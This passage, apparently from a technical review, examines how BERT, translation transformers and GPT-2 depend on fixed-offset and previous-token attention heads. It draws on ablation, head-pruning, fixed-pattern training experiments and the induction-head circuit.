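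The loss also varied widely between tasks, which the mean doesn't show. On CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical, the score fell from 0.47 to 0.31, a loss of 34%. Hassid and colleagues state that the loss never exceeded 20%, but this can't be true of the relative loss on every task. They may have meant 20 points, or the average loss for each model.

About 40% of the average maps put most of their weight on [CLS], [SEP] or both. The position of [SEP] normally varies with the length of the text, so a constant matrix would often miss it. Hassid and colleagues therefore moved [SEP] to the last position, and to the middle of the input when there were two sentences, so that a frozen head could still "do nothing" by attending to it. Without this change, freezing would probably have reduced performance more.

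Attention maps averaged over MNLI worked almost as well on the other tasks as maps averaged over each task's own texts, with scores within 0.01 for RoBERTa-base. The maps therefore seem to capture patterns in the heads that are stable across texts.

Models that performed better with normal attention also lost more when their attention maps were frozen. Hassid and colleagues suggest that better use of attention may be one reason for these models' success. The trend comes from only six models, in three families that differ in training and design, so the cause is unclear. Still, given this trend, the 8% figure may not hold for stronger models.

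### A larger loss on masked words

Freezing the maps did more damage to masked-word prediction, the task the models learned first. Hassid and colleagues measured the damage with perplexity, roughly the number of words a model is choosing between. The base versions of BERT, RoBERTa and DeBERTa had a log perplexity of about 2, which rose by 1 to 1.5 when all the maps were frozen. If the logarithms are natural, perplexity rose from about 7 to between 20 and 33.

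The researchers argued that the models are specialised in predicting masked words and so adapt less well to a change in architecture. To check this, they tested ELECTRA, which learns to detect replaced words instead. Its log perplexity rose by only 0.44, which they took as support for their argument.

But ELECTRA's log perplexity was already 3.51 with normal attention, about as bad as the other models' after freezing, so it had much less room to get worse. Better models also lost more on the other tasks, so the same trend could explain the difference. Another possibility is that predicting an exact word requires more input-dependent attention than classifying a sentence. In "The dog that chased the cats was [MASK]", the most useful word is several positions away from the mask, and in another sentence it may be in a different position.

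### Why removal costs more than freezing

In terms of the two sums, Guan and colleagues removed everything the diagonal heads contributed, while Hassid and colleagues kept the part that depends on position. The results suggest that BERT needs information from nearby words at every token, but that the proportions in which it mixes this information can often stay the same from one text to the next. The NER comparison supports this within a single model. Removing all heads lowered the score by 0.35, while freezing all their maps lowered it by 0.03.

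The two studies differ in their tasks as well as their interventions, since Hassid and colleagues did not use SQuAD and Guan and colleagues did not use average maps. A direct test would freeze only the SQuAD model's diagonal heads at their average maps, again without retraining. If position is what matters, accuracy should stay far above 4.59%.

In *On the Importance of Local Information in Transformer Based Models*, Pande, Budhraja and colleagues (2020) trained BERT-base on four tasks and, without disabling any heads, calculated how much each attention layer's output responds to small changes in its input vectors. Each token's output was most sensitive to tokens within two positions, less sensitive to more distant words with a grammatical link to it, and hardly sensitive to the rest. The nearby group includes the token itself, which may partly explain why that group had the largest effect.

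Removing many heads at once can also exaggerate a head's importance. Later layers receive vectors unlike any in training, and these disturbances can build up when about a hundred heads are gone. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) describes zero ablation as more aggressive than mean ablation for this reason. In its experiments, a reduced model needed more components to maintain good performance when zeros replaced the missing ones.

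The choice between zero and mean ablation doesn't always matter much. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) reports an ablation of the five most important heads for school mathematics in Llama-3.1-8B, a left-to-right model. The score fell by 40.6 points with zero ablation and 36.3 with mean ablation, a difference well within the variation between samples. However, removing five heads disturbs a model much less than removing a hundred.

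Probing can instead understate the damage. Hassid and colleagues' probe was trained on the frozen model's vectors, so it could adapt to them and rely on the least damaged layers. Guan and colleagues' model had to apply its existing output layer to whatever its last layer produced. Losing diagonal heads therefore probably does less damage than the drop to 4.59% implies, and fixed maps probably reduce performance by more than 8% in a model that can't adapt.

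### Disabling one head or one layer

Single heads usually matter very little. Kovaleva and colleagues disabled heads in fine-tuned BERT-base by giving them uniform attention weights, and on every task, disabling certain heads improved the model. The largest gain from disabling a single head ranged from 0.1 points on a sentence-similarity task to 1.2 on MRPC. Two heads had stood out for linking words to their roles in FrameNet sentences, but disabling either one didn't lower accuracy on any task.

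Disabling the entire first layer raised accuracy by 3.2 points on RTE, a small dataset that tests whether one sentence follows from another. On MNLI and another large task, it lowered performance by at most 0.2 points. BERT-base has its broadest heads in this layer, so replacing their attention weights with uniform ones should change them less than other heads. But the layer also contains a next-token head, and disabling that head evidently did little harm.

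These gains may be mostly noise. Prasanna and colleagues fine-tuned BERT five times per task and found that scores had a standard deviation of about 3 points on RTE and 1 on MRPC. The published gains are also the largest among 12 layers or 144 heads, and the best of many small random changes will usually look like an improvement. The finding that disabling a single head rarely does much harm is more reliable.

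Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, reached the same conclusion by setting head outputs to zero (zero ablation). They fine-tuned BERT-base on MNLI and then, one layer at a time, removed every head except the one that worked best alone. Accuracy fell by at most 0.96 points, in layer 9, and none of the 12 changes was statistically significant.

This includes layer 2, where Clark and colleagues counted three fixed-offset heads. Keeping only one head in the layer removes at least two of them, yet accuracy rose by 0.10 points. Fine-tuning changes the early layers little, so these heads probably still had their original offsets. BERT can therefore lose a few previous-token or next-token heads without noticeable harm, presumably because other layers have similar ones. Guan and colleagues' result concerns the loss of every diagonal head at once, which leaves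 no substitutes.

### Which heads survive pruning

To remove heads from the whole model, Michel and colleagues needed an estimate of each head's importance. They multiplied each head's output by a variable $\xi_h$, equal to 1 in the normal model and 0 when the head is gone, and measured how strongly the loss $\mathcal{L}$ responds to it:

$$I_h = \mathbb{E}_x \left| \frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x)}{\partial \xi_h} \right|$$

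The absolute value keeps positive and negative effects from cancelling out across examples. Removing the lowest-scoring heads had no noticeable effect on MNLI until about 40% (58 of 144) were gone. The limit was 50% on CoLA and MRPC and 60% on sentiment. MNLI performance dropped sharply beyond its limit, as expected if heads can replace one another only while enough similar ones remain.

Prasanna and colleagues used the same score to find out what kinds of heads survive pruning. They removed heads and feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, for as long as BERT-base kept at least 90% of its performance. They did this for five fine-tuning runs per task and classified the attention maps of the heads that survived in all five.

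In raw attention, block-shaped and vertical maps were more common among the surviving heads than among all 144 heads. Many important heads were diagonal, a pattern Prasanna and colleagues considered redundant. Heterogeneous maps, the type that might reflect grammar or meaning, had almost no correlation with survival (0.015 for raw attention and 0.025 for attention weighted by vector length).

The surviving heads also differed between the five runs. Agreement was only 0.15 to 0.32, on a scale where 0 means chance and 1 means perfect agreement. Interchangeable heads would produce this result. If four heads supply much the same information about the previous word and the model requires only two of them, small differences in fine-tuning could decide which two remain.

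Retraining can restore much of the lost performance. The components that survived all five runs on MNLI scored 0.34 by themselves, no better than always choosing the most common answer. After Prasanna and colleagues reset them to their pre-trained weights and fine-tuned them again, they scored 0.76, compared with 0.84 for the full model. A set of the same size containing the components least likely to survive reached 0.77. A collapse right after removal, such as the fall to 4.59% on SQuAD, therefore doesn't show that the remaining heads couldn't learn the task.

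Estimates of importance also depend on whether the other heads can adapt during pruning, as *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods* (2023) points out. Michel and colleagues kept the other heads fixed. Voita and colleagues, working with translation models, let all the heads adapt while a penalty gradually reduced their number. According to *A Primer in BERTology*, positional and syntactic heads were the last to disappear. A model that adapts can merge several similar heads into one, which then becomes hard to remove. But the surviving heads may have changed so much that their importance is a poor guide to that of the original heads.

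*VTrans* (Dutta, Gupta and Agarwal, 2024), a later pruning study that let BERT itself adapt, reduced BERT-base from 109 million to 28 million parameters, and the model's average GLUE score fell from 84.8 to 81.0. The pruning was most likely to remove heads that had attended strongly to special tokens or to the current token, and the remaining heads attended more to keywords for the task. Heads that attend to the current token bring in nothing from other words, which fits Hassid and colleagues' test, where the identity matrix did no better than having no heads.

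## Models trained with fixed attention patterns from the start

When researchers disable heads in a trained BERT, they remove output that the rest of the model was trained to use. Fixing the attention weights before training avoids this problem because the rest of the model learns with them in place. Most experiments of this kind use translation models, whose encoders perform well even when nearly all the heads attend to fixed positions.

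A translation Transformer has an encoder and a decoder. The encoder processes the source sentence, and each token can attend to tokens on both sides. BERT is an encoder without a decoder. The decoder produces the translation one token at a time, using self-attention over the tokens produced so far and cross-attention to the encoder's output. The usual measure of translation quality is BLEU, which compares short word sequences in the output with those in a human translation and runs from 0 to 100.

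### Learned gates in a translation encoder

In *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019) studied translation from English into Russian, German and French, using encoders with 48 heads (six layers of eight). They called a head positional if its largest attention weight fell on the same relative position at least 90% of the time. In practice, that position was the previous or the next token.

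The largest weight averaged more than 0.8 in every positional head they found. At most a tenth of those largest weights can fall on tokens other than the neighbour, so the mean weight on the neighbour must be at least about 0.7. These heads would therefore also pass the 50% threshold that Clark and colleagues used for BERT.

Voita and colleagues estimated how much each head contributed to the predicted word by tracing predictions back through the network. Positional heads mostly ranked high. The most important head in the first layer instead favoured rare words, and its largest attention weight was low on average. In a model trained on film subtitles, that head's largest weight fell on the rarest word in 66% of the sentences that contained a word outside the 500 most common. BERT seems to favour rare words too, but through the lengths of their vectors.

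To find out which heads the model could do without, the researchers multiplied the output of each head $h$ by a gate $g_h$ between 0 and 1 and trained with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{translation}} + \lambda \sum_{h=1}^{48} P(g_h \neq 0)$$

The sum is the expected number of open gates, so a larger $\lambda$ closes more of them. Because counting the open gates would give no usable gradient, each gate takes random values during training from a distribution that can produce exactly 0 or 1, and the model learns the distribution's parameters. Nearly all gates ended up fully open or fully closed.

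Voita and colleagues added the gates to a model that had finished training. They kept the decoder fixed so that it couldn't compensate for closed heads, but let the encoder adapt. MT Weekly's *Analyzing Self Attention* (2019) explains that adaptation matters because the rest of the network would be tuned to a head's output even if that output were only noise.

Ten of the 48 heads were enough to stay within 0.15 BLEU of the full model on WMT, a standard translation dataset, and four were enough to stay within 0.25 on subtitles. Positional and syntactic heads remained longest as heads were removed, and a model with 17 heads still had every type that Voita and colleagues had identified. With fewer heads, some positional heads also began to track grammatical relations.

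In a version with gates in the decoder as well, pruning left 5 encoder heads, 9 decoder self-attention heads and 12 cross-attention heads. The pruned model scored 28.90 BLEU, compared with 29.6 for the full model. A model with the same configuration trained from random weights scored 28.41. Extra heads seem to help a model learn, even if it can do without them after training.

*Specialization of softmax attention heads* (2026) offers a possible account of how many heads must remain. Its simplified model could lose all but about one head for each hidden feature it had to detect. This held for softmax variants that let an irrelevant head reduce its attention. With the ordinary softmax, such heads have to put their weight on irrelevant tokens, much as BERT's heads appear to use [SEP].

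### Seven fixed heads out of eight

Raganato, Scherrer and Tiedemann (2020), in *Fixed Encoder Self-Attention Patterns in Transformer-Based Machine Translation*, fixed most of the encoder's heads before training. Their encoder also had six layers of eight heads. In each layer, seven heads used these patterns and the eighth learned its weights as usual:

- the current token
- the previous token
- the next token
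- the left context, starting two tokens back
- the right context, starting two tokens ahead
- the whole sentence, with more weight towards the end
- the whole sentence, with more weight towards the start

The previous-token pattern is the simplest possible fixed-offset head:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } j = i-1 \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The left-context pattern spreads its weight over all earlier tokens except the direct neighbour. Counting positions from 0, its weights are

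$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{(j+1)^3}{\sum_{k=0}^{i-2}(k+1)^3} \quad \text{for } j \le i-2$$

If 20 tokens are in range, the nearest gets 18% of the weight, and the effective number of tokens is about 11. The pattern is therefore fairly broad, though it gives nearby words more weight.

The table gives BLEU scores for models with six encoder and six decoder layers. The last column is for a model with only one head per encoder layer, which learns its weights.

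| Translation | Training sentences | 8 learned | 7 fixed, 1 learned | 8 fixed | 1 learned only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 2.9 million | 25.02 | 24.63 | 24.64 | 23.87 |
| German to English | 2.9 million | 30.99 | 30.61 | 30.56 | 30.17 |
| English to Vietnamese | 133,000 | 29.85 | 31.05 | 31.45 | 28.67 |
| Vietnamese to English | 133,000 | 26.15 | 29.16 | 28.97 | 25.03 |
| English to German | 11.5 million | 26.75 | 26.52 | – | 26.26 |
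| German to English | 11.5 million | 34.10 | 33.50 | – | 32.91 |

With 2.9 million training sentences, the losses from fixing seven heads were not statistically significant. With little data, fixed patterns raised the score by up to 3 points, probably because the model no longer had to learn that neighbouring words matter from so few examples. Even the model with eight fixed heads did about as well, although its encoder's attention did not depend on the words at all.

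A deep decoder may mask some of the loss in translation quality from fixing attention heads. With one decoder layer instead of six, fixing seven heads lowered the German-to-English score from 29.31 to 28.61, a statistically significant drop. The English-to-German score fell by only 0.29.

### Which fixed patterns matter

Raganato and colleagues then disabled one pattern at a time in every encoder layer, without retraining. The table gives the change in BLEU for the models trained on 2.9 million sentences.

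| Disabled pattern | English to German, 6 decoder layers | German to English, 6 decoder layers | English to German, 1 decoder layer | German to English, 1 decoder layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current token | +0.12 | -0.04 | -0.15 | +0.11 |
| Previous token | -3.05 | -3.26 | -5.72 | -5.21 |
| Next token | -2.08 | -1.36 | -1.80 | -1.98 |
| Left context | -1.42 | -2.85 | -4.73 | -5.20 |
| Right context | -0.47 | -0.66 | -0.72 | -0.34 |
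| Learned head | -0.58 | -0.78 | -2.22 | -4.05 |

The two whole-sentence patterns, not shown, never changed the score by more than 0.3. Each gives every token the same vector, as an even average would. The left-context pattern gives each token a different mixture, which may be why it affects the score much more. A broad head can therefore be useful, at least in these models, if its average depends on the token's position.

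The current-token pattern contributes almost nothing, like the identity matrix in Hassid and colleagues' test. It is less clear why the previous token and left context matter more than the next token and right context. BERT doesn't obviously share this preference, since five of its nine strict fixed-offset heads attend to the next token.

As with BERT, disabling a head after training can exaggerate how much a model depends on it. In the English-to-German model, disabling the learned head lowered the score by 0.58 BLEU, but a model trained with an eighth fixed pattern in its place scored 24.64, compared with 24.63 for the model with the learned head. A model trained without the previous-token pattern might also recover part of the 3 to 6 points lost by disabling that pattern after training.

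Words with several meanings are harder for fixed heads. The German word "Bank", for example, can mean a bank or a bench, and the word that settles the question may be anywhere in the sentence. Raganato and colleagues used test sets that pair a correct translation with one that has the wrong sense, and counted how often the model gave the correct one a higher score. On ContraWSD, one of these sets, the accuracies were:

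| Encoder heads | 6 decoder layers | 1 decoder layer |
|---|---|---|
| 8 learned | 83.1% | 80.4% |
| 7 fixed, 1 learned | 83.4% | 79.3% |
| 7 fixed, learned head disabled | 81.6% | 76.1% |

With a deep decoder, the model with one learned head matched the standard model. Disabling that head lowered accuracy with either decoder, and a second test set gave the same result. Raganato and colleagues concluded that the head specialises in meaning. But they again disabled it after training, which also lowers general translation quality. Testing the model trained with eight fixed heads would show more clearly whether distinguishing word senses requires a learned head.

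### Gaussian weights and cross-attention

In the same year, You, Sun and Iyyer (2020), in *Hard-Coded Gaussian Attention for Neural Machine Translation*, fixed self-attention in the decoder as well as the encoder. Each head's weights follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of one token:

$$\alpha_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\, e^{-(j-c_i)^2/2}$$

The centre $c_i$ is the previous token, the current token or the next token. The centre gets a weight of 0.40, the tokens on either side of it get 0.24 each, and the tokens two positions away get 0.05 each, which corresponds to about 4.1 effective tokens. A head centred on the previous token would fail Clark and colleagues' 50% threshold because it gives that token a weight of only 0.40.

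In the best version, encoder heads were centred on the previous and next tokens, and decoder heads on the previous and current ones. The table shows BLEU scores for five of the eight datasets.

| Translation | Sentence pairs | All learned | Self-attention fixed | Self- and cross-attention fixed | Self-attention fixed, one learned cross-attention head |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English to German (small) | 197,000 | 30.0 | 30.3 | 21.1 | 28.2 |
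| Japanese to English | 223,000 | 11.6 | 10.9 | 6.1 | 10.1 |
| English to Romanian | 612,000 | 33.0 | 32.9 | 25.5 | 30.4 |
| English to German (large) | 4.5 million | 26.8 | 26.3 | 21.7 | 23.5 |
| English to French | 10.5 million | 40.3 | 39.1 | 35.6 | 37.1 |

Fixed self-attention lowered BLEU by at most 0.7 on the six smaller datasets and by 1.2 on the largest. When You and colleagues removed self-attention altogether, the English-to-Romanian score fell from 33.0 to 27.0, so the fixed weights supplied nearly all of the 6 points that self-attention contributes.

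Scores were higher when heads attended in both directions. In the first and last encoder layers, centring all heads on the previous token gave at most 28.1 BLEU on the small German dataset, while centring half of them on the next token raised the score to 30.3. The exact shape of the attention curve mattered less, as the score was still 29.8 when each head copied from a single token, as an ideal fixed-offset head would.

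Fixing the cross-attention patterns was much harder, and lowered scores by 4.7 to 10.3 BLEU over the eight datasets. You et al. centred the weights on the corresponding position in the source sentence, adjusted for the average difference in length, but this doesn't account for changes in word order. A German verb may be at the end of a clause while its English counterpart is near the start, so no constant offset connects the two. A single learned head in the decoder's last layer recovered much of the loss.

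A translation model with fixed encoder attention can still match words flexibly through its learned cross-attention. BERT has no cross-attention, so all matching between tokens has to happen in self-attention. This is a strong reason not to infer from the translation results that BERT would do equally well with fixed heads.

Even in translation, models with fixed self-attention were worse at some long-distance relations. Their accuracy at telling correct from incorrect subject-verb agreement was 85.8%, compared with 87.5% for learned self-attention, and the gap grew as the subject and verb got farther apart. Raganato and colleagues found no such difference with a six-layer decoder, perhaps because they left the decoder's self-attention learnable and gave some encoder heads a wider range.

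The feed-forward layers seem to compensate for the fixed attention, so a model trained with fixed heads apparently relies on them more than a standard model does. In a model with four encoder and four decoder layers, removing the feed-forward layers lowered BLEU by 1.8 points when self-attention was learned and by 3.2 points when it was fixed.

Experiments that fix attention patterns from the start of training can show that a model is able to perform a task with those patterns, but they can't show that BERT uses its own previous-token and next-token heads in the same way, or that its other heads are unnecessary. A translation encoder can work with seven of eight heads fixed, yet only 6% of the heads in BERT-base put more than half their attention on one neighbouring token.

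### Fourier mixing in a BERT-style model

FNet is a closer comparison to BERT. Lee-Thorp, Ainslie and colleagues (2021) built it by replacing every attention layer of BERT with a Fourier transform, which mixes the tokens in fixed proportions and has no parameters to learn. Like Devlin and colleagues, they trained their model on masked words and next-sentence prediction, but they used more text.

*FNetAR* (2021) writes a simplified version of this mixing as a constant attention matrix. For $N$ tokens numbered from 0, the weights are

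$$W_{ij} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{N}} \cos\!\left(\frac{2\pi\, i j}{N}\right)$$

FNet's mixing weights depend on the product of the two positions, not the distance between them, so no row acts as a previous-token head. Row 0 adds all the tokens equally, and the other rows weight them in a wave pattern, adding some and subtracting others. FNet therefore tests whether fixed mixing is sufficient, but not whether attending to neighbours is sufficient.

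Lee-Thorp and colleagues also trained several other models for comparison. One learned a constant mixing matrix for each layer, one used random matrices, and one had no mixing between tokens. The table shows scores for the base-size models. In QNLI, a model judges whether a sentence answers a question, and in STS-B it rates how similar two sentences are.

| Mixing | GLUE average | MNLI | QNLI | STS-B | SST-2 | Masked words correct |
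|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attention (BERT) | 83.3 | 84 | 91 | 89 | 93 | 68% |
| Learned constant matrix | 77.0 | 74 | 80 | 67 | 94 | 62% |
| Fourier transform (FNet) | 76.7 | 72 | 80 | 79 | 95 | 58% |
| Random matrix | 56.6 | 51 | 61 | 4 | 76 | 26% |
| None | 49.3 | 34 | 52 | Failed | 48 | 13% |
| Fourier, with attention in the last two layers | 80.6 | 78 | 88 | 86 | 94 | 63% |

FNet's GLUE average is 92% of BERT's, but a model can earn part of that score without mixing information between tokens. Excluding STS-B, where the model without mixing failed, FNet closes 81% of the gap between no mixing and full attention. It closes 82% of the gap in predicting masked words.

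The losses were largest in tasks that compare two sentences, where FNet scored 4 to 12 points lower than BERT on every task. It gained 2 points on film-review sentiment. Hassid and colleagues found much the same weakness when they froze attention maps after training, which removed most of what attention contributed to MNLI. FNet's other parts could adapt throughout pre-training, so the weakness isn't just a side effect of changing a finished model.

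The model with a learned constant matrix could in principle put its weight on neighbouring tokens, but it had only one matrix per layer, so it couldn't have separate previous-token and next-token heads. Lee-Thorp and colleagues didn't train a BERT with 12 heads per layer, most of them fixed to different offsets, which would be closer to the translation experiments.

The GLUE gap between FNet and BERT was smaller at the large size (81.9 against 84.7), but FNet's masked-word accuracy was still 9 points lower (63% against 72%). Lee-Thorp and colleagues attributed the smaller gap to BERT-large's less stable training. FNet-large also predicted fewer masked words correctly than BERT-base, despite having more than twice as many parameters, so its missing attention parameters can't explain its lower accuracy.

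Learned attention helped most near the output. After 100,000 training steps, a model with two attention layers at the top predicted 52.6% of masked words correctly, compared with 49.7% when those layers were at the bottom and 48.6% with no attention. This fits with BERT-base's fixed-offset heads being concentrated in its early layers, which may depend less on attention weights that change with the words.

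### Random and position-based attention in later experiments

Dong, Noci and colleagues (2025), in *Is Random Attention Sufficient for Sequence Modeling?*, tested fixed attention weights and fixed parameters separately in left-to-right models similar to Llama. One model used constant random matrices as its attention weights. Another kept its query and key matrices at their random starting values, but its attention weights still changed with the input because the vectors multiplied by those matrices changed.

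| Attention | Log perplexity on Wikipedia text | Retrieval accuracy | Review sentiment accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 2.78 | 100% | 90.55% |
| Frozen query and key matrices | 3.07 | 97.01% | 90.86% |
| Random constant weights | 3.73 | 11.24% | 92.56% |

In the retrieval task, the model is given up to 30 pairs of symbols and then has to produce the partner of one symbol. The right pair can be anywhere, so a model with constant attention weights fails. A model with frozen query and key matrices does almost as well as one whose matrices are trained, because its attention weights still depend on the input. For the same reason, it doesn't count as evidence for fixed patterns. Sentiment is easy for all three models, as it was for FNet.

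*Transformers Learn Faster with Semantic Focus* (2025) found a similar contrast with sparse attention, in which each token can attend to only some of the others. Models learned more slowly than with full attention when the choice of tokens didn't depend on the input, and they stayed below 95% training accuracy on two tasks. When the choice did depend on the input, they did about as well as with full attention or better.

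*Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* (2026) gives a theoretical result for one-layer models that must detect whether a particular symbol occurs in an input of any length. For any single attention head fixed in advance, there is some symbol that the output layer can't learn to detect with arbitrarily small error. For example, a head that averages evenly over the input dilutes any symbol that appears only once in a long input.

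### Local windows in newer encoders

Newer encoders restrict where heads can attend but let them learn their weights. *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (2024), which introduced ModernBERT, describes full attention in every third layer and a sliding window of 128 tokens in the others. The sliding window is meant to save computation on long inputs of up to 8,192 tokens.

This design was still in use in 2026. *Mecellem Models* (2026) describes encoders that use local attention windows in two of every three layers and were trained from scratch on about 113 billion tokens of mostly Turkish text. *A Causal Language Modeling Detour Improves Encoder Continued Pretraining* (2026) uses the same architecture for French and English, in versions with 22 and 28 layers.

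A window of 128 tokens is far wider than the fixed patterns in the translation models. A head with this window can learn to attend to the previous token, to a grammatical partner 40 tokens away, or evenly to everything in range. On inputs as short as the ones Clark and colleagues used, the window would exclude few tokens, and a token in the middle could attend to the whole input. ModernBERT's success therefore suggests that most layers don't need to attend to very distant tokens, but not that their attention weights could be fixed regardless of the input.

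Different heads may also benefit from different ranges. *MSWA* (2025) tested this in a language model by varying the attention window across heads and layers, from 16 to 1,024 tokens. The model had a perplexity of 28.92 on Wikipedia text, compared with 29.93 for a uniform window of 256 tokens, and used slightly less computation.

*MDLMPE* (2026) provides some evidence for a local preference by adding a Gaussian preference for nearby tokens to LLaDA-7B, a text generator much larger than BERT that also learns by recovering masked tokens. The model was then fine-tuned on 50,000 examples. Narrowing the window from the full length to 3/16 of it reduced perplexity from 16.77 to 16.13, but narrowing it further to 1/8 gave 16.26. The improvement is under 4%, and LLaDA had learned its attention heads before the researchers added the window.

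## What previous-token heads do in decoder-only language models

Ablating BERT's fixed-offset heads shows how much the model depends on them, but not how later layers use their output. Studies of decoder-only models such as GPT-2, which predict text from left to right, have found that previous-token heads supply information that a later head needs to continue a repeated sequence.

Decoder-only models have no next-token heads because a causal mask sets the attention logit for every later token to minus infinity, which makes that token's attention weight exactly 0. Unlike BERT, these models use the vector at each token to predict the next token. In "Dogs chase cats", the model predicts "cats" from the vector at "chase", and information about "Dogs" can reach that vector only through attention.

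### The previous-token head in GPT-2 small

The previous-token head that Vig and Belinkov found in GPT-2 small is head 11 in layer 4. Both numbers start from 0, so the head is in the fifth of the model's 12 layers.

Each head's average attention distance was calculated using 10,000 Wikipedia sentences. A pure previous-token head has a distance of 1, and a head that spreads its attention evenly over a 28-token sentence has a distance of about 7. Distances were shortest in layers 2 to 4 and longest in the deepest layers. Layers 0 and 1 may have had longer distances than layers 2 to 4 because many of their heads have high entropy. Across all heads, distance and entropy had a correlation of 0.61.

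Heads that attended over shorter distances matched grammatical links better (a correlation of -0.73 between distance and match), as expected from position alone. The chance of a link fell from 42% for adjacent tokens to 7% for tokens 5 apart and 2% for tokens 10 apart.

Head 1 in layer 5 had the longest average attention distance in the model, 14.2 tokens, but its entropy was only 0.41 nats, equivalent to spreading attention evenly over about 1.5 tokens. It attended to individual words in repeated phrases, which often occur far apart. This behavior, one layer after a previous-token head, is what one would expect from an induction circuit. Vig and Belinkov wrote before anyone had described that circuit, and they didn't test whether the two heads work together.

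### The induction circuit step by step

In 2021, Elhage and colleagues described the induction circuit in small models with two attention layers and no feed-forward layers. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, then looked for it in larger models. An induction head attends to the token that followed an earlier copy of the current token, and makes the model more likely to predict that token again. For example, after "dogs chase cats and dogs", it favours "chase".

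One attention layer can't do this, because a head's attention logit depends only on the vectors at two positions. "Chase" is the right target because of the word before it, and the vector at "chase" doesn't contain that word until a previous-token head in an earlier layer has copied it there.

| Position | Token | Word copied from the previous position | Does the copied word match "dogs"? |
|---|---|---|---|
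| 1 | dogs | – | No |
| 2 | chase | dogs | Yes |
| 3 | cats | chase | No |
| 4 | and | cats | No |
| 5 | dogs | and | No |

At position 5, the induction head makes its query from the current token, "dogs". Its keys are based mainly on the copied words, so position 2, which holds a copy of "dogs", gets the highest logit. The head then takes information about "chase" itself from position 2 and raises the model's score for "chase" as the next word. Position 1 also contains "dogs", but the head doesn't attend to it because no copy of "dogs" was added there.

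In terms of vectors, let $M$ be the matrix that the previous-token head applies to the word it copies. If the head gives nearly all its weight to the previous token, the vector at position $j$ becomes roughly $w_j + M w_{j-1}$. Leaving out layer normalisation, the induction head's logit then includes the term

$$w_i^\top A\, M\, w_{j-1}$$

where $A$ combines the induction head's query and key matrices, as before. The circuit works if this term is large whenever $w_i$ and $w_{j-1}$ are the same word. It doesn't depend on which word that is, so an induction head can also continue a repeated sequence of random tokens.

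Elhage and colleagues call this K-composition, because one head's output becomes part of another head's keys. In the two-layer model they examined in detail, only one first-layer head had significant K-composition with second-layer heads. It attended mainly to the previous token, and slightly to the current token and the one two places back. When the current token had not appeared earlier in the text, the induction heads attended to the first token and did nothing, much as BERT's heads seem to do when they attend to [SEP].

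Induction heads can also form without previous-token heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* mentions evidence of a "pointer-arithmetic" mechanism in GPT-2, in which one head finds an earlier copy of the current token and retrieves its position, and a later head attends to the position after it. This requires position information in the tokens' vectors. Like GPT-2, BERT adds position vectors at the input, so it could in principle use the same mechanism.

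Most newer decoder-only models use rotary position embedding, which creates fixed offsets differently, but the first step of the circuit is the same. Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, attribute this step to a slash-dominant head that attends one token back.

### Evidence for the circuit

Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning as the improvement in a model's loss between the 50th and 500th tokens of a text. Early in training, the improvement was less than 0.15 nats. Between about 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, it rose to about 0.4 nats, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. Induction heads formed in the same period. One-layer models developed neither induction heads nor much in-context learning.

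Because this timing is only a correlation, Olsson and colleagues also removed heads one at a time from smaller models. In small attention-only models, almost all the in-context learning came from induction heads. The researchers considered the evidence weaker for models with feed-forward layers, and they did not remove heads from their largest models.

Feed-forward layers seem to matter for copying. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), the best induction heads in eight small open models scored between 0.869 and 0.978 on a test where a random head would score about 0.011. Disabling the top induction head in Pythia-70M lowered a copying score by 1.41, but disabling the feed-forward part of the same layer lowered it by 2.16. Either the feed-forward part contributes to copying, or removing it disrupts all later computation.

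These ablations removed induction heads, so they test the role of previous-token heads only indirectly. A change of architecture gives more direct evidence. Olsson and colleagues let each head $h$ mix the key at each position with the key before it:

$$k'_j = \sigma(a_h)\, k_j + \big(1 - \sigma(a_h)\big)\, k_{j-1}$$

Here $\sigma(a_h)$ is a learned number between 0 and 1. With this change, the key at "chase" can include "dogs" without an earlier layer, so the model no longer needs a previous-token head for this step. One-layer models then developed in-context learning, and deeper models developed it earlier in training. Both results are evidence that previous-token heads are part of the circuit. The effect was larger in small models, so the evidence is weaker for large ones.

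*Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) tested 1.7-billion-parameter models with a special copying head. At a sequence length of 128, these models had 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models, and copied more accurately. If previous-token heads exist mainly to support induction heads, these models should also need fewer previous-token heads.

In a large model, several previous-token heads may pass information to the same induction heads. The survey *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) reports redundancy in these connections. Disabling one previous-token head could therefore have little effect even if the circuit is important, as with BERT's apparently interchangeable heads.

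### Joining the pieces of a split word

Early attention heads also help combine the pieces of a word, a process called detokenization. *From Tokens to Words* (2024) describes it as a general function of early layers and cites earlier observations of heads that merge word pieces. When BERT splits "flightless", for example, a previous-token head could bring information about "flight" to "less".

Kamoda, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-based Analysis of Detokenization in Language Models*, looked for this function in the weights of GPT-2's first attention layer. They split the attention logit into six terms, the four that Ke and colleagues had used for BERT and two more from the query bias. The terms that depend only on position favour nearby tokens. The word-word term favours pieces that belong together. In head 4, for example, it ranks "Liber" highest for the piece "tarian".

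Kamoda and colleagues scored how well each head's word-word term picks out pairs that form a real word or phrase, on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The best of the 12 heads scored 0.88, and the worst 0.29. The best heads therefore respond to content as well as distance, so they aren't strictly fixed-offset heads. Because the analysis used only the weights, it can show that these heads are suited to joining pieces of words and phrases, but not how much the model relies on them.

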